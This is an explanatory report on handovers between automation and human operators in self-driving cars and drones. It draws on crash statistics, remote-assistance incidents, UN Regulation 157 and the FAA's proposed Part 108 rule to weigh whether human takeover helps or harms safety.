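Like California's collision reports, NHTSA's list leaves out takeovers that prevented a crash. Some commenters on the order asked that companies also report near misses or successful interventions by the automation, but NHTSA declined because of the extra work. NHTSA describes the order as a way to find defects early.

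Crashes after accidental overrides may be especially likely to go unreported under the current rule. For a Level 2 car, a company has to report a crash only if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The need for a tow makes a crash reportable only for systems at Level 3 and above. The 55 override crashes in NHTSA's detailed analysis caused one injury in total. If a Tesla drifts into a ditch after an override, Tesla no longer has to report the crash if the airbags don't open and nobody needs hospital treatment.

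## Driverless fleets and the mistakes of remote helpers

If the driving seat is empty, nobody can switch off the automatic steering by leaning on the wheel. So if takeovers were a major source of crashes, removing the driver should lower the crash rate. Waymo's driverless cars have now driven far enough to test this. Driverless fleets still depend on remote staff, who respond to the cars' requests for help and, at Tesla, sometimes drive the cars. A few mistakes by these staff have led to collisions.

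### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

The most independent recent figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. They left out motorways, where the driverless cars did not yet run. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles and people about 222 billion, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

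Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin, where it had not yet opened a public service, so that result is presumably based on few miles.

Teoh and colleagues had to judge which crashes to count, because companies had to report even trivial contacts, whereas American drivers failed to report more than half of their crashes to the police in 2019. They read the company's account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on it. By their percentages, about 108 driverless crashes met or might have met that standard, including some by Waymo's former rival Cruise. Even if all 108 were Waymo's, chance alone would give a 95% confidence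 interval of roughly 61% to 74% for the reduction, so the real interval must be wider.

Waymo publishes newer figures, covering about 271 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply about 3 crashes instead of 58, and an interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. There were 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, or about 78 instead of 435, with an interval of 78% to 86%. These intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

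Waymo's peer-reviewed studies are older. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that study found reductions of 80% in crashes with a reported injury and 55% in police-reported crashes. A follow-up covering 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

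Comparing insurance claims avoids the problem of differing crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to newer cars with modern driver assistance.

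### One fleet with and without test drivers

These results fit the prediction, but they compare driverless cars with ordinary motorists. To isolate the effect of takeovers, a company would have to run the same software on the same streets in the same year, with test drivers in half the cars. No company appears to have published such a trial.

Chen and Shladover (2024) came closer by comparing crash rates within one city, San Francisco, for supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos, driverless Cruises and Uber drivers. But a supervised car may be running newer software on streets its company considers too hard for a driverless one. The crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined can't settle the question either. About 54 of the police-reportable ones happened with a test driver aboard, but no national rule makes companies report how far their cars drive, so there is no supervised crash rate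 to compare.

A rough comparison is possible only for Waymo, using airbag crashes. The first two rows below come from the company's Phoenix study, and the second row includes simulated as well as actual crashes.

| | Airbag crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test drivers aboard, Phoenix, 2019 | 3 | 6.1 million | 0.5 |
| The same driving without takeovers, simulated | 8 | 6.1 million | 1.3 |
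| Driverless, five areas, to June 2026 | About 78 | 271 million | 0.3 |
| Human benchmark for the driverless miles | About 435 | 271 million | 1.6 |

On these figures, removing the test drivers in 2019 would have more than doubled the rate of airbag crashes. The later driverless cars did better than the 2019 fleet would have done with or without test drivers, most plausibly because the software improved. The test drivers had mainly prevented angled collisions at intersections and driveways, and driverless Waymos later showed their largest advantage over human drivers at intersections.

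Even the improvement over the supervised fleet is uncertain. With three crashes in 6.1 million miles, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1 and 1.4 per million miles. The locations also differ, since the later figures include central San Francisco. A company removes its test drivers only when it believes the software can drive without them, so driverless miles come from the software and streets where a takeover would have helped least.

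The low crash rates therefore show that a fleet can be safe without anyone in the car to take over, but not how many crashes takeovers used to cause. Having a person aboard doesn't guarantee a low rate either. Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service with safety monitors in the cars, yet its robotaxis there crashed about once every 57,000 miles up to early 2026, according to an Electrek estimate reported by Fortune (2026). That count includes bumps at 1 or 2 mph, so it isn't comparable with the airbag figures.

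Removing the driver also creates problems that don't show up in crash rates. San Francisco officials counted 92 incidents with Cruise cars in the second half of 2022, according to Fortune (2023). In June 2022, a Cruise car ran over a fire hose in use at a fire. Another time, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, though a test driver might well have kept the car still.

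### Advice and remote driving

A driverless car can request human help when its software can't find a way to proceed. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or suggests a path while the software continues to drive. In remote driving, the person steers and controls the speed from a distance. Only remote driving is a takeover in the sense used here, but bad advice can also put a car in danger.

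In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's remote staff can only advise its driverless trucks. A truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

Waymo's reply describes a similar arrangement. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. They take requests from a common queue rather than watching particular cars, and the software usually resolves the issue before an agent answers. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent is on duty, so the agents could be steering the cars only a small part of the time. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a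 stopped car to leave a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training.

Tesla allows its remote operators more control. It said in its reply that, as a last resort, they can take direct control if the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

Signal delay matters much more when a remote helper drives the car than when the helper only gives advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car covers 1.3 metres in that time, about the distance it needs to stop under full braking. The companies that gave figures reported typical one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds, but Tesla gave none.

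A car that relies on remote advice can keep checking its surroundings while it waits, but where it waits also affects safety. During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo cars appeared to stop in intersections and traffic lanes. A car that stops where it is may avoid a crash but still be a hazard to everyone behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that these jams show why SAE's definition of a minimal-risk condition needs a lower limit.

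### A wrong answer about a school bus

The clearest official record of bad advice from a remote helper concerns a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped to pick up children shortly before 8 a.m., with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

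The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the agent answered.

The car was already stationary, so the wrong answer very probably led to the violation. The software might have moved the car anyway, but it had at least identified the vehicle as a possible school bus. Markey's office uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars will reject unsafe advice. That criticism seems fair, although this advice was harder to reject than a path through a visible obstacle. The car had requested a fact that its software could not establish with confidence, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

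Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent's location makes a missing licence less likely, because the staff Waymo exempts from holding an American licence work in the Philippines. Signal delay is also a poor explanation, because Waymo's typical delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds and the bus stood there long enough for several cars to pass. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't describe the picture the agent saw or determine the probable cause.

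Remote agents can't be the only cause of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Federal regulators opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a bus in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. The NTSB mentions an agent's answer only in the January case. It later began investigating another case in Austin, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

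Remote help can also work as intended. After a Waymo car hit a girl near a school in Santa Monica that same January, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Three Tesla crashes under remote control

Tesla has reported three low-speed crashes in which a remote operator was moving the car. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) summarises the company's filings:

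| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor aboard asked for help with navigation | The operator took over and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | The car went onto a grassy slope, and the operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph |

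Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* confirms the two Austin cases and adds that no passengers were aboard. Electrek doesn't report what the operators could see, so it isn't clear whether they misjudged the picture, reacted to a delayed one or steered badly. In Houston, the stump may have been invisible to any driver.

These crashes are better evidence that a takeover can cause a collision than most of those in California's test records. In at least two of them, the car was stuck and not about to hit anything before the operator stepped in, and it would probably have stayed there if left alone. The operators still had a reason to step in, because the software had failed to finish the trip and a stranded car can block traffic. Sending someone to collect the car would have avoided these collisions but left it in the way for longer.

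Speed limits would have made the Austin crashes milder. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at Waymo's 2 mph limit has about a sixteenth of the energy it has at 8 mph.

Crash reports leave out remote interventions that avoided a crash, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in the reports ended in a collision doesn't show how often remote driving fails. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often Tesla's operators take control. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in.

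The federal crash database can't fill the gap. Companies state who was operating the vehicle, but Tesla used the "remote" category only for the Houston crash, so a search for it would miss both Austin cases. Teoh and colleagues point out that the category covers remote advice as well as remote driving. In their data, crashes in this category were about twice as likely as others to be police-reportable, but they all involved Cruise cars, so the difference may reflect that company's driving or reporting rather than any effect of remote help.

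### One pilot and a hundred delivery drones

A remote pilot of delivery drones may be responsible for dozens of aircraft. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots from the drone-delivery company Wing in the company's simulator, with its normal display. The pilots supervised a target of 25 to 30 airborne drones in one session and 80 to 100 in the other.

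Each hour-long session alternated between routine flying and unexpected events. First one crewed aircraft approached the delivery area, then two did, and finally the weather turned bad. Adams and colleagues designed the aircraft encounters so that the pilot would have to watch closely but not pause the operation. The only major intervention they planned was a pause when the weather changed, about 52 minutes in. The pilot would make it with a command to the whole system of up to 100 drones, and never had to fly one by hand.

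The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements and other signals, on a scale where 20 to 59 counts as normal. Workload generally stayed in that range and did not differ significantly between the sessions. The pilots also showed good to very good situational awareness when questioned during the tasks. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance.

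That claim is too strong for an experiment with six pilots, in which even a substantial difference could fail to reach significance. All six also did the session with more drones second, so practice may have hidden some of the extra work. Something new also happened about every 10 minutes, whereas Bainbridge was worried about long, uneventful watches.

The study does support the narrower claim that one person can supervise many drones for at least an hour without becoming overloaded, if the drones handle nearly everything themselves and the pilot's main intervention is to pause them. How well that person would cope with a drone that suddenly needed individual help remains untested. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase with conditions they expected to make the job harder, such as larger and more varied delivery areas.

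## Rules and designs that lengthen, restrict or remove the handover

The Wing pilots could pause up to a hundred drones with one command but never had to steer one. An American proposal would make similar arrangements normal for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. International rules for Level 3 cars keep the handover but give the driver more time. China is keeping the Level 2 driver in charge and tightening supervision.

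| Rule | Effect on the handover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 cars | Gives the driver at least 10 seconds in most cases, then stops the car | In force since January 2021, extended to higher speeds in January 2023 |
| China's draft standard for Level 2 cars | Leaves the driver responsible and monitors them more closely | Published in September 2025, planned to apply from 2027 |
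| US Part 108, for drones beyond the operator's sight | Replaces direct control with high-level commands | Proposed in August 2025, final rule due by 7 December 2026 |

### Ten seconds, then a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. UN treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but a car may now use the system at up to 130 km/h if it can also change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

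The reason for a takeover request determines when the car must issue it. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a system fault, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

If the driver does nothing, the sequence at 130 km/h is:

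| Time after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, shuts off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | The warning escalates and includes something the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimal-risk manoeuvre begins, with hazard lights on |
| About 19 s | The car stops, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |
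| Afterwards | The system switches off and stays unavailable until the driver restarts the car |

The regulation sets 4 m/s² as the normal upper limit for braking in this manoeuvre, about half of full braking, which gives drivers behind more time to react. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the first 10 seconds and another 163 metres while stopping, so it would have to request a takeover at least about 520 metres before a planned exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

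The car must stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, but a car that can't change lanes stops in its own lane. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately, so the driver isn't guaranteed 10 seconds to take over.

Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in experiments, although the slowest driver in one unhurried test took more than 25 seconds. The requirement that the car keep driving during the wait probably matters more than the exact length of the wait. The system has to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it uses, and it must brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent. If the driver responds late to a blocked lane, the car should therefore stop instead of crashing. The driver of the Xiaomi in Anhui had no such guarantee because she was using a Level 2 system.

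These rules set requirements and don't show how the cars perform in practice. Above 60 km/h, for example, the car only has to try to reduce the chance of hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard. To judge whether 10 seconds is the right wait, a regulator would need to know how often drivers miss the request and how often other vehicles hit a car that has stopped this way. A longer wait would mean fewer stops, but it would also keep the system in control for longer after it has issued the request.

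### Is the driver available?

A driver who is asleep or in the back seat cannot respond to a takeover request. Under Regulation 157, the car must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

The system also has to check for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. After 15 seconds without a suitable response, it must request a takeover. If a driver falls asleep just after passing the check, up to 55 seconds could pass before the car begins to stop, even if it does so as early as permitted. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in that time.

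The regulation has a stricter test for giving control back, because a Level 3 driver doesn't have to know what is on the road until the takeover request comes, and blinking doesn't show that they know. If the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. The driver can also switch it off by steering or braking firmly enough while holding the wheel.

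This test would detect a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at a phone, but not one who watches an obstacle and hits it anyway, as the drivers in Gothenburg did. It also can't ensure steady driving, since Merat and colleagues found that steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. The regulation allows but doesn't require the car to fade out its steering support after the handover, which might help during those seconds.

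### Overrides that the car may refuse

Several provisions address the kinds of takeover that went wrong in Teslas. To prevent a nudge of the wheel from overriding the automated steering, manufacturers must set a threshold for both force and duration, and vary it according to how attentive the driver is. They must also protect the off switch against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, and the car must make sure that the driver is steering when the automation switches off.

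When the system switches off, it must also turn off cruise control and any other continuous driving function, but emergency braking must stay on. This rules out the combination behind Tesla's override crashes, in which the car stopped steering but held its speed.

The regulation also lets the system weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. On El Camino Real, such a system could have resisted the test driver's swerve into the motorcycle's path. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed.

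According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", which is hard to reconcile with these provisions. The provisions also depend on the car detecting danger correctly. If it mistakes a shadow for a motorcycle, it could stop the driver from steering around a real obstacle. The regulation permits but does not require manufacturers to let the car suppress the driver's input, so they have to decide how far to trust their sensors over the driver.

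### Responsibility after the request

According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars approved under Regulation 157 and designed to work in the United Kingdom should qualify for the official list of self-driving vehicles, but officials decide each case separately.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. A takeover request starts a transition period, and the immunity lasts until the person takes control or the period runs out. The government plans to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Under a separate act from 2018, the insurer compensates the victims of an accident that a car causes while driving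 itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Holding drivers liable for ignoring a takeover request gives them a reason to respond. But responsibility returns at a fixed moment, when the driver may still be regaining awareness of the road. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds is legally driving, although they may not yet know what is in the next lane. Courts will have to decide how much to expect of such a driver.

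Newer UN rules rely less on fixed times. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems, including driverless ones, and sent it to the main UN forum for vehicle rules. Manufacturers would have to make a documented case that their system is safe, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and report on how their cars perform in real traffic. Those reports could provide evidence of how often drivers miss a takeover request, which Regulation 157 lacks.

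### Closer supervision in China

For Level 2 cars, a separate United Nations regulation leaves responsibility with the driver, and China has kept the same division.

In April 2025, less than three weeks after the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do. The ministry's draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, published in September, would require cars to monitor whether drivers are paying attention.

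Monitoring is worth doing because it can catch a driver who is asleep or reading a phone. But the Gothenburg crashes and those after Tesla's recall suggest that it isn't enough, because it can't detect a driver who is watching the road and expects the car to brake.

The restriction on advertising addresses that expectation more directly. Honest advertising might lower people's trust in the car before they drive it, but it can't do much about trust that may build up during hours of faultless driving.

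### Flying by command

The American proposal, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), would create a new set of rules called Part 108. A company now usually needs an individual waiver from Part 107, the general rules for small drones, to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator who needs 20 waivers.

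Part 108 would replace the remote pilot with a flight coordinator, who may oversee several drones at once. A company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 delivery drones or 25 survey drones. Coordinators wouldn't need a pilot's certificate, only five hours' supervised experience with the model of drone they oversee. They would have to log another five hours every 12 months to stay current. The manufacturer would have to state in its manual how many drones one coordinator can handle.

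The limit on manual control comes from a design requirement called simplified user interaction. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation instead of controlling the aircraft directly. It describes this both as a "prohibition on manual pilot control" and as a design approach that "effectively precludes" it. A coordinator could presumably still order a drone to turn back or land, but couldn't fly it manually. According to Pilot Institute, the drone would also have to remain stable by itself in abnormal conditions, including bad weather and equipment failures.

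In the preamble to the proposal, quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA argues that the pilot's role has been shrinking and that the industry has come to "rely on technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight". The agency concludes that coordinators don't need to be certified as pilots.

That passage describes an industry trend. It isn't evidence that pilots' interventions cause accidents, and accident records give only limited support for that claim. The argument is stronger when it rests on scale, because a person overseeing dozens of drones can't maintain the up-to-date picture of each one that Bainbridge thought necessary for taking over, so a control stick would be of little use in most emergencies.

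Restricting pilots to commands would prevent some of the errors behind earlier accidents. They couldn't leave a throttle stick in the wrong position or confuse left and right while steering a drone that is flying towards them. But they could still give wrong commands, as the Watchkeeper crashes showed.

### Objections to Part 108

The FAA received more than 3,000 comments by October 2025. DLA Piper reports that industry groups and many operators objected to the loss of manual control. They argued that it would remove a human backup and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots.

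The second objection is especially strong because the proposal would also end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight. A company whose pilots manually fly drones to inspect bridges couldn't simply continue under the old rules. Operators with waivers asked for a route into the new system that would take account of their safety records. A record of thousands of uneventful flights under manual control would be a good reason for an exception.

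Another concern was the risk to crewed aircraft, which groups including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the Air Line Pilots Association feared would increase, according to the aviation reporter Jack Daleo. Under the proposal, drones would have right of way over some low-flying aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically. The drones wouldn't be allowed to broadcast on the system that crewed aircraft use, so they might not detect each other in time.

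Manual control wouldn't help with that problem, because a coordinator miles away can't see an aircraft that the drone's sensors have missed. Better detection would help, but the proposal requires drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only over the most densely populated areas.

The final rule is late. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to publish it within 240 days, or by about 1 February 2026. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay partly to a government shutdown and to a second round of comments on tracking and detection technology. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the White House office that reviews regulations has had the rule since 10 July, and the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December 2026.

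Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said at an industry event that what the public had seen was "very much what's coming". His remark suggests that the FAA hasn't rewritten the proposal from scratch, though he wasn't speaking about manual control in particular.

### An automatic launch after the Believer crash

A small British accident shows that a company can remove a risky handover while keeping human control. The AAIB's *Believer* (2020) describes a test flight at Solent Airport in Hampshire on 2 May 2020. The Believer is a foam drone with two propellers, a two-metre wingspan and a maximum weight of 6.5 kilograms. Its operator was using it to test the electronics for a larger drone that would fly to the Isle of Wight.

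The plan was to launch the drone by hand while a safety pilot flew it manually with a radio controller. Once it was flying steadily, the crew would switch on the automatic flight system. The ground station operator would then tell the safety pilot to turn off the controller. The crew had already completed two successful flights that day.

On the third flight, the safety pilot turned off the controller before the automatic system was on. He wrongly believed he had heard the instruction. The crew had been working long hours for several days, and the AAIB thought fatigue might have contributed.

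Neither the pilot nor the autopilot was now flying the drone. Its software detected the lost signal and, as designed for manual mode, cut the throttle to idle and put the drone into a descending turn to end the flight. The drone was about 235 metres up, and the pilot couldn't switch the controller back on and regain control before it hit an open part of the airfield at more than 40 metres per second. Nobody was hurt.

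This was a handover from a person to a machine, so it isn't evidence about people taking over from automation. The handover had two steps, and doing them in the wrong order left nobody in control. The only safeguard was a spoken instruction, which failed because the pilot thought he had heard it.

The operator changed the design so that the drone takes off in automatic mode, and the safety pilot can correct its path or, in an emergency, switch off the automation and take full control. The operator also made the drone's response to a lost controller signal change automatically with the flight mode, so losing the signal in automatic mode no longer ends the flight. Previously, someone had to remember to disable the response that ended the flight.

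With these changes, switching off the controller too early on a normal launch should do no harm, because the automation is already flying the drone. The same mistake could still cause a crash if the pilot had taken full control first. The pilot may also have to take over close to the ground after only watching the automation, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. The AAIB's report includes no later flight data to show whether the operator's accident rate fell. The changes still seem worthwhile, because the pilot now has to take over only in emergencies instead of on every flight.

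### How well researchers have tested such designs

There is little research on handovers in drones. Grindley and colleagues reviewed studies of handover between levels of automation, with delivery drones in mind. They read 188 publications in full and included 52, which covered drones, crewed aircraft, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments on takeover time in cars alone.

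The publications proposed improvements to displays, training, automation and the way organisations work. Grindley and colleagues conclude that researchers need to better understand how well these measures would work for drones, so their review doesn't support preferring any one of the three regulatory approaches. A longer warning might help a drone pilot as it helps a driver, but a drone that has lost satellite positioning may not be able to hold its position while the pilot gets ready.

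For *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues interviewed firefighters in Thailand, who preferred to get information from a dedicated drone pilot instead of directly from an autonomous drone, partly because automatic alerts could be ambiguous and they wanted a person to check them. Boonyard and colleagues also argue that automated systems often fail to show clearly when someone should take control. They recommend combining lights, sounds and vibrations, and adding a countdown before the handover.

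These suggestions are sensible, and Regulation 157 already requires a similar combination of signals in cars. But they come from a position paper that doesn't test the designs. Also, the firefighters mainly wanted a person who can interpret what the drone finds, and a coordinator without a control stick could do that just as well.

### When removing control reduces accidents

If a design removes human control, nobody can step in when the automation is wrong. For example, when a false altitude reading sent one of Chambers and colleagues' drones towards the ground, its pilot could step in. Under a strict version of the Part 108 design, the pilot could only have sent a command to the same automation that was using the false reading.

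Whether that cost is worth paying depends on three numbers. Let *q* be the share of takeovers in which the automation would otherwise have crashed, *r* the chance that the person prevents such a crash, and *s* the chance that an unnecessary takeover causes one. If all crashes are equally bad, removing manual control reduces their number only when

*q* < *s*/(*r* + *s*)

Suppose one unnecessary takeover in 100 causes a crash, and a skilled pilot watching a single drone can prevent half of the crashes that the automation is about to have. The pilot should then keep manual control if more than about 2% of takeovers (0.01/0.51) are needed. A coordinator with 100 drones might notice the problem in time to prevent only one crash in 20. The threshold then rises to about 17%, and the case for removing manual control becomes much stronger.

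These values are invented, but they show why a single rule for all drones is hard to justify. The FAA's approach suits a delivery company flying a hundred aircraft at once better than it suits an inspection company whose pilot watches one drone beside a bridge. A rule could allow manual control where one person watches one drone and restrict it where one person watches many.

The three numbers also depend on design. Regulation 157 lets the car resist a dangerous swerve, which is meant to lower *s*. Clearer warnings could raise *r*. Better automation lowers *q*, but it also leaves people with less practice at taking over, which may lower *r*.

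The drone at Wallsend is a difficult case for a rule that removes the control sticks. In a narrow sense it was still stable after its compass error, but only someone using the sticks could have brought it back. A regulator should require a demonstration that a drone can land safely after losing its position, heading and automatic return all at once before removing the sticks.
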